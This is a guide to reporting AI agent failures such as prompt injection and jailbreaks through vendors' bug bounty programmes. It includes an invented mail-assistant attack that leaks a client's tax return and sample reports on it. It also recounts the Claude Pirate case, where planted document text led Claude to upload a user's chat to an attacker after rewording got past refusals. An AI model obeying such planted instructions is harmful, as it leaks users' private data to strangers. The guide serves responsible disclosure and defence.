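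Asana excluded bugs with "no measurable security impact". That is reasonable when a chatbot is rude to a user who provoked it. An agent's actions usually leave evidence of measurable impact, such as a copy of a tax return in the outbox. The rule works less well when the harm is an omission, such as a summary that leaves out an urgent deadline because of a planted instruction. Such omissions could qualify under Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules*, which covered its AI products until late 2025 and accepted injections into tools whose responses feed decisions that directly affect the victim.

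The "expected behaviour" argument depends on whether one looks at the model or the product. Anyone in the field expects a language model to obey planted text occasionally, but the accounting firm did not expect its mail assistant to send a client's papers to a stranger. The argument is stronger when a vendor has documented the specific behaviour and the user has chosen it. For example, Anthropic has documented a mode of its coding agent, Claude Code, that accepts file edits automatically. Other software on the computer may run the edited files, and Anthropic considers that the responsibility of the user who turned the mode on. People may disagree about how much responsibility a user should carry, but this is at least a decision about one feature, whereas a vendor could use "models sometimes do that" to excuse almost anything.

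AI failures are hard to reproduce. Brown and Jaycox (2024), writing as Google staff in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet*, explain that even a well-written report with a clear video sometimes isn't enough, because closely related models respond differently and further tuning can make a problem disappear and come back. When an analyst can't reproduce a failure, they can't tell whether the report is wrong, they made a mistake, or the failure occurs only once in a hundred tries. This is a good reason to ask testers how many times they tried and how often the failure occurred. Rare failures still matter, since an attack that works once in a hundred tries would succeed about a hundred times across ten thousand inboxes.

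The argument that nobody can patch the problem holds only for failures that no simple control can stop. OpenAI's policy described model issues as ones that "cannot be fixed directly", which is a fair description of a model's tendency to obey planted text. But an agent also has a scaffold, and in the invented tests, a confirmation step there stopped all of the mail assistant's harmful sends. A tester can answer the objection by including that result in the report.

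Google's point about the user's own session fails for indirect prompt injection, where the attacker and the victim are by definition different people. It is also weaker for jailbreaks when the model can take actions. For example, if a customer gets a shop's customer-service agent to refund a purchase they never made, the shop loses money even though the customer attacked only their own session.

GitHub's reason was that it would "accept the low risk as a security/usability trade-off". Any company may make that choice, but it can become outdated. An integrator that accepted the risk when its assistant could only read mail should reconsider before letting the assistant send mail.

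Brown and Jaycox gave two more reasons for leaving jailbreaks out of Google's programme. The company rewards the first person to report a bug, and it is hard to decide when two jailbreaks are the same. There may also be infinitely many jailbreaks. Both problems apply to prompt injection, since an attacker can reword hidden text endlessly. With agents, though, bugs could be counted by the missing control. Every wording that leads to the same unapproved email could be one bug, and an unapproved calendar edit would be another. Anthropic similarly pays one bounty for several flaws with the same underlying cause.

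### Attacks that make an agent act

In October 2025, Google announced a separate reward programme for its AI products (Kotsovinos and Flynn, 2025, *How we’re securing the AI frontier*). It covers attacks that change a victim's account or data or leak sensitive information without the user's approval (SecurityWeek, *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*). The top base reward was $20,000, for changing a victim's account or data through a flagship product such as Gemini or one of the main Workspace applications. A leak of sensitive data could earn up to $15,000. Multipliers for good reports could raise the reward for a single flaw to $30,000 (Infosecurity Magazine, *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*).

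SecurityWeek also reported that prompt injections were out of scope, which could easily put off a tester with a valid finding. The exclusion can't cover all prompt injections, because one of Google's own examples of a qualifying bug, described in OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K*, is an injection that summarises someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker. The mail assistant's failure was very similar. Google's older rules accepted hidden injections that changed a victim's account and excluded misleading content that users produced in their own sessions. The newer programme probably makes the same distinction.

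Google does pay for such reports. TechRepublic's *Google Bug Hunter Claims $500K From AI-Assisted Vulnerability Pipeline* (2026) puts Google's 2025 payments at $350,000 through the AI programme and $890,000 for AI-related flaws overall. But in the first year of Google's AI bounties, only about one in six of more than 140 reports led a product team to mitigate the problem. Brown and Jaycox note that this was similar to the rate for Google's other bug reports.

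Microsoft rates a prompt injection by what it achieves and how much the victim has to do. An attack that steals another user's data or performs privileged actions in that user's name is Critical if it needs no interaction, and Important if it needs one or more clicks. Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* offers $8,000 for Critical flaws in this category and $4,000 for Important ones, but only a tenth of those sums if the report is incomplete.

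The mail assistant's failure doesn't clearly fit either level, because the employee asked for a summary of the day's mail but never opened or clicked anything from the stranger. It is unclear from Microsoft's definitions whether an ordinary request to the assistant counts as interaction, so the tester should describe exactly what the employee did.

The Copilot bounty covers the consumer version. A bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot, the workplace version that runs in Outlook, was open only from 17 February to 18 March 2026 and only to participants in a hacking event. A tester who finds the same failure in Outlook today should still report it, because Microsoft reviews reports that fall outside a bounty and may pay for them under its standard award policy.

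OpenAI (2026) opened its Safety Bug Bounty in March 2026 for risks that don't meet the definition of a security vulnerability. The first risk it lists is text from an attacker that reliably hijacks a victim's agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful. OpenAI will also consider other harmful actions by its agents if the report shows plausible and material harm. This is one of the few bounty categories that might cover a failure without an attacker, such as a coding agent deleting a folder nobody mentioned. Covered products include the Atlas browser, the coding agent Codex and ChatGPT's connectors, and the top reward is $7,500, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*.

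OpenAI's older security bounty continues alongside the new one and covers cases where a user can reach data or functions beyond their permissions. An agent failure could fit either programme. Staff from both sort submissions and may move them between programmes, so a report shouldn't be rejected just because the tester chose the wrong one.

Anthropic's public bounty covers infrastructure and code but not what its models write, and it has no rule on prompt injection. This leaves it unclear whether the bounty covers an agent that sends a file without permission. In the notes on Claude Code, Anthropic does welcome reports of ways to bypass the dialog that asks the user before a command runs, although it warned in May 2026 that it would probably close many as duplicates while it worked on a broader fix. That dialog is a *security boundary*, a limit on access or action that the vendor commits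 to enforcing. A report that shows an agent crossing a security boundary is much more likely to be accepted than a report that a model can be misled.

Mozilla's 0DIN, a bounty for flaws in many companies' AI systems, has the clearest division between models and applications. For applications, 0DIN's *Program Scope* covers injections that can make the product read, write or execute something it shouldn't. A flaw that leaks emails or files is a read violation and earns $1,000 to $5,000. One that changes or deletes data can earn up to $7,500, and one that runs commands or acts on outside systems can earn up to $15,000. If an injection changes only the model's output, the report belongs in the section for models.

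In April 2026, 0DIN's list of applications had eight products, including Cursor, Microsoft's Copilot and Perplexity's Comet browser. There are exceptions to what it accepts. 0DIN marks prompt injection as not applicable for Gemini in Google Workspace, which is probably the closest of the eight to the mail assistant.

### How often an attack must succeed

OpenAI accepts reports of third-party prompt injection only if the behaviour is reproducible at least 50% of the time. It doesn't specify how many attempts this requires, and with only a few runs, chance can easily push the measured rate above or below 50%.

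The attack on the invented mail assistant passes with 24 successes in 40 runs (60%), but its interval starts at 45%, so the true rate could be below half. The tester would need about 100 runs at the same success rate to bring the whole interval above 50%. Even if the true rate is exactly 60%, an analyst who tries the attack ten times has about a one-in-six chance of seeing fewer than five successes. The tester should therefore send the full counts and the exact setup, so that a few unlucky attempts don't decide the outcome.

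If the mail assistant ran on the other model from the swap test, it would still leak the tax return nearly a quarter of the time, but that rate would fall below OpenAI's threshold. Attackers can also repeat an attack until it works. If each attempt independently has a 10% chance of success, sending the attack to 20 employees gives an 88% chance that it works at least once.

A fixed threshold can also exclude a partly fixed problem. If further training cut an attack's success rate from 60% to 40%, the remaining problem would drop out of scope. A tester might then spend days rewording the attack to get its success rate back above 50%, although a different finding would help the vendor more.

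The 50% rule still gives testers a definite target, whereas Meta's policy excluded issues that "cannot consistently be reproduced" and left testers to guess what that meant. It also spares analysts from chasing attacks that worked only once, like many in Dziemian and colleagues' competition. The threshold is defensible for paying bounties, but integrators shouldn't use it to decide whether to fix an agent that handles other people's mail, because it is far too high for that purpose.

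### Jailbreaks and other unwanted output

When OpenAI launched its first bug bounty in April 2023, it excluded the content of model prompts and responses unless they had a further, verifiable effect on security, TechTarget reported. A 2024 version of the rules placed this exclusion between two warnings, in capital letters, to stop and not skim. OpenAI explained that safety problems in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", and asked people to report them through a feedback form.

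OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty now pays when planted text makes an agent act against its user, but public reports of jailbreaks are still out of scope. Its examples of excluded jailbreaks include getting a model to use rude language or repeat information that is easy to find with a search engine. Google's first criteria for AI bugs (2023) similarly excluded harmful answers that were already available online.

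Companies make exceptions for the jailbreaks that worry them most, usually in programmes that testers must apply to join. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited applicants to find a single prompt that would get ChatGPT's agent to answer all ten of the programme's questions about biological and chemical threats. Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new *universal* jailbreak, a technique that works across a wide range of prompts. The jailbreak must get past the classifiers that guard Anthropic's models and extract detailed answers to a set of questions about biological threats, so one that produces only a single forbidden answer doesn't qualify.

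A tester with an ordinary jailbreak therefore has to use a less prominent route. Google directs such reports to its in-product feedback tools, and Anthropic takes them by email. Microsoft accepts reports of harmful content through its main security portal, under the heading "AI derived harm", but these reports don't typically earn a bounty. To decide whether a report is in scope, Microsoft considers how deep the model's answer goes and whether the information is available elsewhere. It investigates in-scope reports but doesn't give them a severity rating.

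0DIN is the exception, since it pays for ordinary jailbreaks of other companies' models. In June 2026, its *Program Scope* page listed rewards of $500 to $1,000 for bypassing a model's safety training. The program covered models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and others, but excluded some results, such as answers about illegal drugs from most Claude models. A payment from 0DIN doesn't mean the model's provider has accepted the report.

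### Products that run on another company's model

Microsoft, which integrates OpenAI's models into Copilot, excludes flaws in those models from its Copilot bounty and tells testers to report them directly to OpenAI. The bounty does cover third-party components of the service if the report shows a security impact on Copilot itself. Where to send a report therefore seems to depend on whether it shows an effect on the product. A report that Copilot sends a user's data to a stranger would go to Microsoft, while a report that the model obeys hidden text in a minimal agent loop would go to OpenAI.

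The second report may not fit OpenAI's rules well. The Safety Bug Bounty covers risks in OpenAI's own products, and its rule on injection refers to hijacking a victim's agent, such as OpenAI's browser or ChatGPT agent. It doesn't list a model's weakness inside somebody else's product. OpenAI does consider flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete remedy. The tester could still argue that this flaw qualifies, but further training is hardly a discrete remedy.

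Other integrators give testers less detail. Glean, which sells AI search for companies, listed data exfiltration and insecure output handling as in-scope attacks on language models, without further explanation. Piao and colleagues put Glean in the same group as Adobe. Even a bare list would help the mail assistant's tester, who would know from it that the company will consider a leak through the model.

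Some policies cover flaws that another company may have to fix. Anthropic reserves the right to share a report with third parties to get a flaw fixed, and may pay $100 when it has coordinated a fix by another company. That is a small reward for what could be a serious flaw, and a tester who knows which company should receive the report would do better to send it there as well. OpenAI accepts reports of flaws in connectors and MCP integrations that could cause material harm. Testers must also follow the terms of any third party whose service they touch, so OpenAI's permission to test doesn't cover the connector operator's systems.

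The customer can be responsible too. Microsoft's bounty for Microsoft 365 Copilot excluded flaws in agents that users had designed insecurely. If the accounting firm had built its own mail assistant with Microsoft's tools and given it unrestricted permission to send, the first report would have to go to the firm.

### Changes to the rules

A tester should read the current rules on the day of the report, because vendors change scope most often. More than 57% of the policy changes that Piao and colleagues recorded concerned scope or which flaws were eligible. Vendors also close whole programmes, as in May 2026, when Anthropic stopped taking submissions to its unpaid disclosure programme and moved reporting to its public bounty.

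Bounties have also closed because of invalid reports written with AI. On 1 October 2026, Google stopped accepting product vulnerabilities through its open-source software bounty because of a rise in mostly invalid automated submissions. According to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*, Google has promised an update in the first quarter of 2027 and asks researchers to use its other programmes until then. The pause could affect a tester whose finding turns out to be in open-source code that Google maintains, but it doesn't close the AI programme.

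Anthropic requires a working demonstration with every submission and may close false or theoretical reports from scanners or AI tools as "Not Applicable". Repeated runs with a record of the agent's actions should satisfy the demonstration requirement, even if the tester used AI to find the flaw.

### Where the mail-assistant finding and a jailbreak would fit

The second column of the table applies only if the programme covers the mail assistant. The third column is about a plain jailbreak that produces one forbidden answer. Being in scope doesn't guarantee a reward, and vendors and testers sometimes disagree about how the rules apply to a particular report.

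| Programme | Mail-assistant finding | Plain jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| Google's AI reward programme | Accepted; close to one of Google's own examples | Excluded; use the product's feedback function |
| OpenAI's Safety Bug Bounty | Accepted if it works at least 50% of the time | Excluded; private campaigns cover selected harms |
| Microsoft's Copilot bounty | Accepted; Critical or Important, depending on what the user has to do | Normally no reward; report as "AI derived harm" |
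| Anthropic's public bounty | Probably accepted if the agent bypasses a permission check; the rules don't mention prompt injection | Excluded; send to the model-safety email address |
| Anthropic's model-safety bounty | Excluded | Excluded unless universal and about biological threats |
| 0DIN, applications | Accepted as a read violation in a listed product, with exceptions | Belongs in the section for models |
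| 0DIN, models | Belongs in the section for applications | Accepted for listed models, with exceptions |
| A small integrator with no AI rules | Possibly accepted; describe it as sending data without authorisation | Probably not accepted; report to the model provider |

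## Writing a report that each recipient can act on

Even when fully completed, some vendors' forms may not give engineers enough information to reproduce the failure. The forms often have no field for the number of runs, the tools the agent had or the result of swapping the model, so the tester has to put these in a free-text description. If two companies need to act, the tester usually has to complete two forms, which may have little in common.

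### What existing forms ask for

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compares 12 systems for reporting AI failures. Four belong to AI developers (one to Anthropic, one to Google and two to OpenAI). The rest include those run by security bodies such as CISA and the CERT Coordination Center, and databases that collect reports of failures in any vendor's systems. The comparison uses forms viewed between July 2025 and January 2026, so some may have changed since.

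They also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including nine from AI developers and four from vulnerability coordinators. The security researchers in the group used early prototypes of a new form to report real flaws they had already found.

The study, published at the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, identifies five problems. Many AI researchers did not know which reporting channels existed or what would happen to a report after they sent it. Organisations accepted reports of different kinds of failure and classified them differently. They also asked for different information and often failed to ask for details that engineers needed. The study found little evidence that AI developers shared reports with competitors whose models might have the same flaw. Finally, few reporting systems warned reporters about material that is illegal to possess, such as sexual images of children.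 A tester whose agent produces such an image could break the law by attaching it as evidence.

The forms varied widely in length, from 7 fields in OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd to 53 in the one for MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Much of the difference was in optional fields, as OpenAI required 4 fields and MITRE 15. Only three of the 12 systems let people report anonymously.

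People who receive reports wanted more detail, but those who write them warned that too many required fields would put people off. The more serious problem is that most forms had a field only for the model's name, or left everything else to free text. Developers told Longpre and colleagues that they also needed the model's version, how the reporter accessed it, and the reporter's location, which can determine which laws apply. Someone might use Claude through Anthropic's website, its API or Cursor, for example. For an agent failure, the means of access is probably the most useful missing detail, because it shows whose scaffold surrounded the model.

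### How FLARE-AI works

Longpre and colleagues built an open-source reporting system, also called FLARE-AI, to deal with these problems. Reporters first answer three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intent could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If they answer yes to the third, the site stops the normal process and directs them to the appropriate authorities.

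The other two answers determine whether the site classifies the case as a real-world incident, a security incident, a vulnerability or a hazard. The mail assistant's failure, found in a test with a made-up mailbox, would be a vulnerability. If a coding agent had already deleted someone's data with no attacker involved, that would be a real-world incident.

The reporter then completes the remaining steps, which cover the affected system, the flaw and its effects. The site shows only the fields that fit the earlier answers. Six fields are required, and a detailed report can use up to 30. The site also shows the vendor's policies for the selected product, so the reporter can check which rule the behaviour may have broken.

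At the end, the site suggests recipients and produces a file in JSON-LD, a format that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download the file without sending it, or send it to several recipients at once. One possible recipient is the CERT Coordination Center, which can contact other affected vendors, according to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*.

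The site opened on 1 July 2026 as a demo that delivers reports only to a few organisations that have agreed to receive them (Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre, 2026, *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One*). A tester who uses it should therefore keep the downloaded file, send it directly to any company the site doesn't yet reach, and ask for an acknowledgement.

It is also unclear how much FLARE-AI helps. The prototype sessions led to practical improvements, such as an "unknown" option for reporters who can't identify the model. But Longpre and colleagues leave to future research how it affects reporting rates, triage efficiency and coordination between companies. They also give no figures on repair times, and nobody appears to have published any of these results since the launch. In August 2026, *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026)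 still described the project as early-stage and dependent on AI companies choosing to take part.

An easier form could also make triage harder. In Knight's *You Can Now Sound the Alarm on AI Behaving Badly* (2026), Rumman Chowdhury, who runs the AI evaluation company Humane Intelligence, warned of a flood of reports, many of them minor. She also said that reporting schemes need the backing of credible organisations. A bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in June 2026 could provide some of that backing, since it would have NIST develop standards for AI flaw reports and maintain a central database.

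FLARE-AI has two limitations for reporting agent failures, both of which a tester can work around. Run counts and steps to reproduce the failure are optional. Each submission also sends every developer essentially the same report, though with more technical detail than incident databases provide. That suits a jailbreak that works on ten companies' models, because all ten need the same information. The mail assistant's integrator and model provider need different requests, so the tester should prepare two reports.

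### What an agent report should contain

| Part of the report | What to include | Why the recipient needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model and product | Exact versions, test dates, country, and whether access was through a website, app or API | To recreate the same setup |
| Tools and permissions | Tools switched on, what each could do without approval, and any changed settings | To see what made the harm possible |
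| Transcript | At least one complete harmful run, with every tool call and result | To find the step where the agent went wrong |
| Runs and successes | Attempts and harmful outcomes for each setup, and the rule for counting them | To judge how often the failure happens |
| Harm shown | What was lost or changed, who could cause it, and what the user had to do | To set the severity |
| Results by layer | Counts from the minimal loop, the model swap and the added control | To choose a fix |
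| Other recipients | Who else has a report, and since when | To coordinate fixes and avoid duplicate work |
| Publication plans | The intended date, and what will stay private | To schedule the fix and the advisory |

The transcript should come with the product's ID for the conversation, if it has one. For its workplace Copilot bounty, Microsoft told testers to click the "thumbs down" button under the response, enter "MSRC report" followed by the conversation ID, and repeat the ID in their submission. The ID can help engineers find their logs of the run, which may show prompts and filter decisions the tester never saw. The transcript is still needed because the vendor may not have kept the logs.

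Microsoft also asked how the tester would expect the system to behave. This is worth including even when no form requires it, because a vendor may reply that the agent worked as designed. The best evidence of the expected behavior is the vendor's own description of the product. If the vendor promises on the mail assistant's help page that the assistant sends mail only at the user's request, the tester should quote that sentence.

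A tester should be more careful about explaining the cause. Researchers whom Longpre and colleagues consulted pointed out that outsiders often can't know whether a failure came from the training data, user feedback or the system prompt. The layer tests avoid some of this guesswork. For example, the provider can check a report that the model still obeyed the text without the application's system prompt. It is more likely to dispute a claim that its safety training is inadequate.

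Different wordings of the same attack usually belong in one report, with a count for each wording. Security researchers in the consultation worried that many near-identical submissions could overwhelm a reporting system.

Before sending anything, the tester should check that the first company's terms allow a report to the second. Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Gleave, who heads the testing organisation FAR.AI, warn that the non-disclosure agreements in OpenAI's and Anthropic's application-only bounties leave it unclear whether a tester may tell another company that the same jailbreak works on its model. Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks has no such agreement and explicitly lets researchers inform other affected vendors.

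### The mail-assistant report in two versions

Security teams are already struggling with machine-written reports, which Leong (2026), in *AI Bug Report Slop Floods Apple And Hides A $200K MacOS Flaw*, describes as overloading them. An analyst with a long queue may read only the first few lines, so these should cover what the agent did and how often. In the samples below, Model A is the invented name of the assistant's model, and all the details are hypothetical. This is the version for the integrator:

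> Title: Mail assistant emails a client's document to a stranger without asking the user
>
> What happens: A stranger sends the user an email containing hidden text. When the user asks for a summary of the day's mail, the assistant takes a tax return from another message and emails it to the stranger. The user doesn't open the stranger's message, click a link or approve anything. According to your help page, the assistant sends mail only when the user asks it to.
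>
> How often: 24 of 40 runs, counted from the outbox.
>
> Tested: Mail assistant 3.2, web version, default settings, UK work account, 23–25 November 2026. According to your documentation, it uses Model A. The assistant could read mail, open attachments and send mail without approval. The mailbox contained only invented messages and documents.
>
> Results by layer: With your optional setting "Confirm new recipients" switched on, no document left the mailbox in 40 runs. The dialog appeared in 23 runs, and the tester declined each time. In a separate check, the assistant still completed all 20 ordinary tasks. With another company's model in your product, the document went out in 9 of 40 runs. In a short script without your product, Model A tried to send it in 22 of 40 runs.
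>
> Request: Please switch on "Confirm new recipients" by default. A list of approved addresses would be stricter, because it doesn't rely on the user reading a dialog.
>
> Who else knows: Model A's provider received a separate report on 27 November, which does not name your product.
>
> Publication: Planned for 25 February 2027, without the hidden text. Please get in touch if you need a different date.
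>
> Attached: The test message, a full transcript with its conversation ID, and logs of all runs, including those without a failure.

The version for the provider leaves out the product and concentrates on what the model does in the minimal loop:

> Title: Model A follows instructions hidden in an email and tries to send out a private document
>
> What happens: A short script asks Model A to summarise the day's mail and supplies the messages as the result of a tool call. One message, from a stranger, contains hidden instructions. Model A then calls the sending tool to email a private document to the stranger.
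>
> How often: This happened in 22 of 40 runs. A run counts only if the call includes both the document and the stranger's address.
>
> Tested: The tester ran the 12 October 2026 version of Model A through your API from the UK, with default settings, on 23–25 November 2026. The model had tools for reading messages, opening attachments and sending mail. The two-sentence system prompt contains no instruction to send anything.
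>
> Comparison: In a commercial product, another company's model sent the document in 9 of 40 runs with the same hidden text. The tester wrote that text using Model A, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference between the models.
>
> Harm: A product could leak documents this way if it lets Model A read strangers' mail, open private files and send messages without approval. The tests covered one such product.
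>
> Request: Please train the model to follow such hidden instructions less often. Please also run the attached script 100 times on the current version and on the next one, and share both counts.
>
> Who else knows: The product's maker received its own report on 27 November. The tester will name the company if it agrees.
>
> Publication: The tester plans to publish on 25 February 2027, without the hidden text. Please get in touch if you need a different date.
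>
> Attached: The complete script with its system prompt, tool definitions and test message; request IDs; and the output of all 40 runs

The tester withholds the product's name from the provider because the provider can reproduce the failure without it, and each extra person who knows the product is unfixed could leak that information. The integrator may prefer to be named so that it can work on the problem with the provider, and the tester can ask. If one company makes both the model and the product, there is little reason to hide the name, but two versions of the report may still help because different teams will probably change the model and the product.

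The two reports may also need different labels. Transluce's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, which covers flaws the organisation finds while evaluating AI systems, separates security vulnerabilities from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly undesirable and likely to help malicious actors do concrete harm soon, and it must have a specific, feasible technical fix. The integrator's problem fits this definition well because the fix is a setting the company already offers. The provider's problem is harder to classify because more training may reduce the failure without ending it. Calling it a behavioural flaw might be more accurate but could send the report to a slower queue, so the title of the provider's report describes the behaviour and lets the provider choose the label.

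### How many runs a 50% threshold needs

OpenAI's 50% rule doesn't require a confidence interval, so the tester can reasonably submit the mail assistant's 24 successes in 40 runs (60%). But the confidence interval for that rate extends down to 45%, so a sceptical analyst could object that the true rate may be below 50%.

To see how many successes would answer that objection, suppose the true rate is exactly 50%. In *n* runs, the expected number of successes is *n*/2, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the count typically varies by chance, is half the square root of *n*. A 95% interval extends about 1.96 standard deviations in each direction. Its lower end is therefore above 50% only if the number of successes exceeds

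*n*/2 + 0.98 × √*n*

For 40 runs, this gives 20 + 6.2, so the tester needs at least 27 successes. For 100 runs, it gives 50 + 9.8, so the tester needs at least 60.

| Runs | Fewest successes needed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 90% |
| 20 | 15 | 75% |
| 40 | 27 | 67.5% |
| 100 | 60 | 60% |
| 200 | 114 | 57% |

With 60 successes in 100 runs, the lower end of the interval is 50.2%, just above the 50% threshold, but a more conservative calculation puts it at 49.7%. A tester with a result this close shouldn't put much weight on whether it passes.

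Planning for 100 runs is also risky. Even if the attack's true success rate is 60%, the tester has only slightly better than an even chance of seeing 60 or more successes. With 200 runs, the chance of reaching the required 114 successes is about 83%. Strong attacks need far fewer runs, since nine successes in ten runs are enough to pass.

The tester should choose the number of runs in advance. Someone who checks the total after every run and stops as soon as it passes the threshold will pass too often by luck. Adding 60 runs to the original 40 is fine if the setup hasn't changed and the report gives the combined total, whatever it is. If the vendor updated the model between the two batches, the report should keep them separate.

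Most reports don't need this much precision. tianpan.co's *The Prompt-Injection Bug Bounty*, a personal blog post on designing these programmes, suggests giving the success rate over at least 20 attempts, along with the model version, settings, tools and a log of at least one success. Twenty attempts are enough to show that a common failure wasn't a fluke, but too few to test a claim about 50% well, because 12 successes in 20 fits any true rate from about 39% to 78%. For a serious failure in a product people already use, the tester should send the first 40 runs straight away and add more later if the vendor asks.

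### Attacks that rarely succeed

An attacker can make up for a low success rate by trying repeatedly. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. An attack that works 1% of the time has an even chance of succeeding at least once in 69 attempts, and a 95% chance in 299. Sending 299 emails costs almost nothing, and the attacker can spread them across many companies.

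The attempts may not be independent, though. The attack might work only on people who keep tax returns in their mailbox, so repeating it on someone who doesn't would never succeed. Recipients may also notice the strange messages, and a mail filter may block the rest after the first few. The tester can check some of this by repeating the attack on several test mailboxes with different contents. If all the successes come from one mailbox, the report should describe how it differs from the others.

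Estimates of total harm also depend on how often the agent encounters an attack. The post on tianpan.co describes an agent that makes a million tool calls a day, some of which can send money, and calculates that an 8% success rate would mean 80,000 unauthorised transfers a day. That is true only if every call encounters an attack and could make a transfer. If one call in 10,000 met both conditions, there would be eight unauthorised transfers a day. Eight would still be a serious problem for the people who lost money, and the smaller figure is much easier to defend to a vendor.

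For a rare failure, the report should therefore give the raw count, what another attempt would require of the attacker, and what the victim would notice when an attempt fails. Suppose a different hidden text makes the mail assistant send a document in 3 of 100 runs. The true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 8%, so an attacker would need between 8 and 68 emails for an even chance of getting a document.

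## Answering “out of scope” and “working as intended”

Suppose the mail assistant's integrator closes the report after a day and replies, "Out of scope. Prompt injection is a known limitation, and the assistant is working as intended." That reply contains several claims, and the tester needs to know which one the company is relying on before answering. Some refusals are correct. A refusal is most worth contesting when an outsider gained something the product should have kept from them.

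### Six things a refusal can mean

| Reply | What the vendor is claiming | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programme | The failure may be real, but another team or company handles it | Ask who handles it and whether the vendor will transfer the report |
| Known issue | Someone reported it earlier, or engineers are already working on it | Ask when the fix is due, and offer to retest |
| Cannot reproduce | An analyst tried it and saw no harm | Ask how many times they tried, and with what version and settings |
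| No security boundary crossed | Nobody gained access or powers they shouldn't have | Name who gained what, or accept the refusal |
| Documented risk the user accepts | The outcome is bad, but the vendor warned about it and the user chose it | Compare the warning with the default settings and with what the user saw |
| Intended design | The outcome is what the designers wanted | Quote the vendor's own description of the product |

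A vendor may say that the tester reported to the **wrong programme**. This claim is right if the other team can change the part that failed. GitHub, for example, sends reports about its Copilot chat extension for the editor Visual Studio Code to Microsoft, which owns and maintains the extension. The claim is probably wrong if the tester has already stopped the harm by changing a permission and the vendor points to a team that can only retrain the model. Programmes can also pass a report back and forth. Anthropic's security bounty sends reports about model behaviour to a safety address, while its model-safety bounty sends technical flaws back to the security side. The tester should treat a report as transferred only when the new team confirms receipt.

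**Known issue.** A report is a true duplicate if the fix for the earlier one would stop this failure too. The tester usually can't see the earlier report, so the only reliable check is to retest after the fix. Microsoft doesn't normally pay for a type of flaw if it is already investigating broad mitigations for it, so even the first report of a particular leak may earn nothing. Sometimes "known" only means that everyone knows language models can be misled. In that case there may be no fix coming, so the tester should ask.

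**Cannot reproduce.** The significance of a failed attempt depends on the attack's success rate. If an attack works 60% of the time, there is only about a 6% chance of three failures in a row, so the analyst's setup probably differs from the tester's. If it works 3% of the time, there is about a 74% chance of ten failures in a row. The tester should rerun the original test before replying, because the vendor may have changed the model since.

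**No security boundary crossed.** To check this claim, the tester can list what each person could do before and after the attack. If nothing changed, the vendor is right. GitHub's bounty rules for Copilot apply this test to a coding agent that works on an assigned repository (a project's store of code). GitHub considers it normal for the agent to read that repository, even if a stranger's text influenced the agent. A report qualifies if the agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or if its changes get into a protected branch without the required review.

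**Documented risk the user accepts.** This argument is strong when the user saw the specific risk and chose it. If Copilot describes a change and the user approves it, GitHub holds the user responsible for the result. To qualify for a reward, the tester must show the change happening without the confirmation that step normally requires. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes flaws of this kind that GitHub fixed in Copilot's agent mode, which could have let attacks leak access tokens or run code without any confirmation. The argument is much weaker when the risky setting is the default or the warning is very general. An incomplete warning can itself be a finding, and Anthropic may pay $100 for a report that leads it to document a security risk.

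The vendor's documentation is the best evidence of whether a behavior is intended. GitHub states that anyone allowed to assign issues in a repository can direct its coding agent, so GitHub will reject a report that a colleague did so. But a vendor can intend a feature without intending every use of it. The mail assistant's designers meant it to send mail for its user, but nothing on the help page suggests they meant to let strangers use it too.

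### The Claude report that Anthropic closed in an hour

In October 2025, Claude could run code in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that Anthropic had recently allowed to connect to the internet. By default, the sandbox could connect only to a short list of addresses, which was intended mainly for downloading software but also included Anthropic's own API.

In *Claude Pirate*, on the blog Embrace The Red, the security researcher Johann Rehberger describes a way he found to misuse this. In his demonstration, a user asked Claude to summarise a document containing planted instructions, and Claude collected the user's last chat conversation and uploaded it to the attacker's Anthropic account. He calculated from the documented upload size limit that an attacker could take up to 30 megabytes at once.

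Rehberger reported this through HackerOne on 25 October. Anthropic closed the report an hour later as "explicitly out of scope", saying it considered this a model safety issue. Rehberger published his account, and by 30 October Anthropic had told him that such data exfiltration flaws were in scope and that it should not have closed the report. He attributes the closure to a "process hiccup" at the company. SecurityWeek's *Claude AI APIs Can Be Abused for Data Exfiltration* also says that Anthropic reversed its decision after he published.

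An analyst could easily have made this mistake. Anthropic's disclosure policy at the time excluded "adversarial testing of our models" and "content issues with model prompts and responses", and it directed safety issues and jailbreaks to a separate address. Rehberger's attack began with text that misled Claude, and he had to rework that text because Claude refused many earlier versions. Someone who read only that part of the report might well have taken it for a test of the model. But the same policy listed misconfigurations first among its examples of accepted flaws, and a network setting that lets a stranger collect a user's files could well be one.

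The report should have gone to the security team because the data moved from one customer's account to another's. If Claude had only repeated the old conversation on the user's own screen, no outsider would have learned anything. The default network restriction was switched on, so the attack also got past a control meant to stop this kind of theft. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, describes a later version of the attack and explains that the list of allowed addresses is there to protect users from prompt injections that steal their data.

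The destination also shows who could fix the problem. Rehberger suggested that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account. The sandbox's engineers could enforce that without retraining Claude, and the fix would work even if Claude kept obeying planted instructions.

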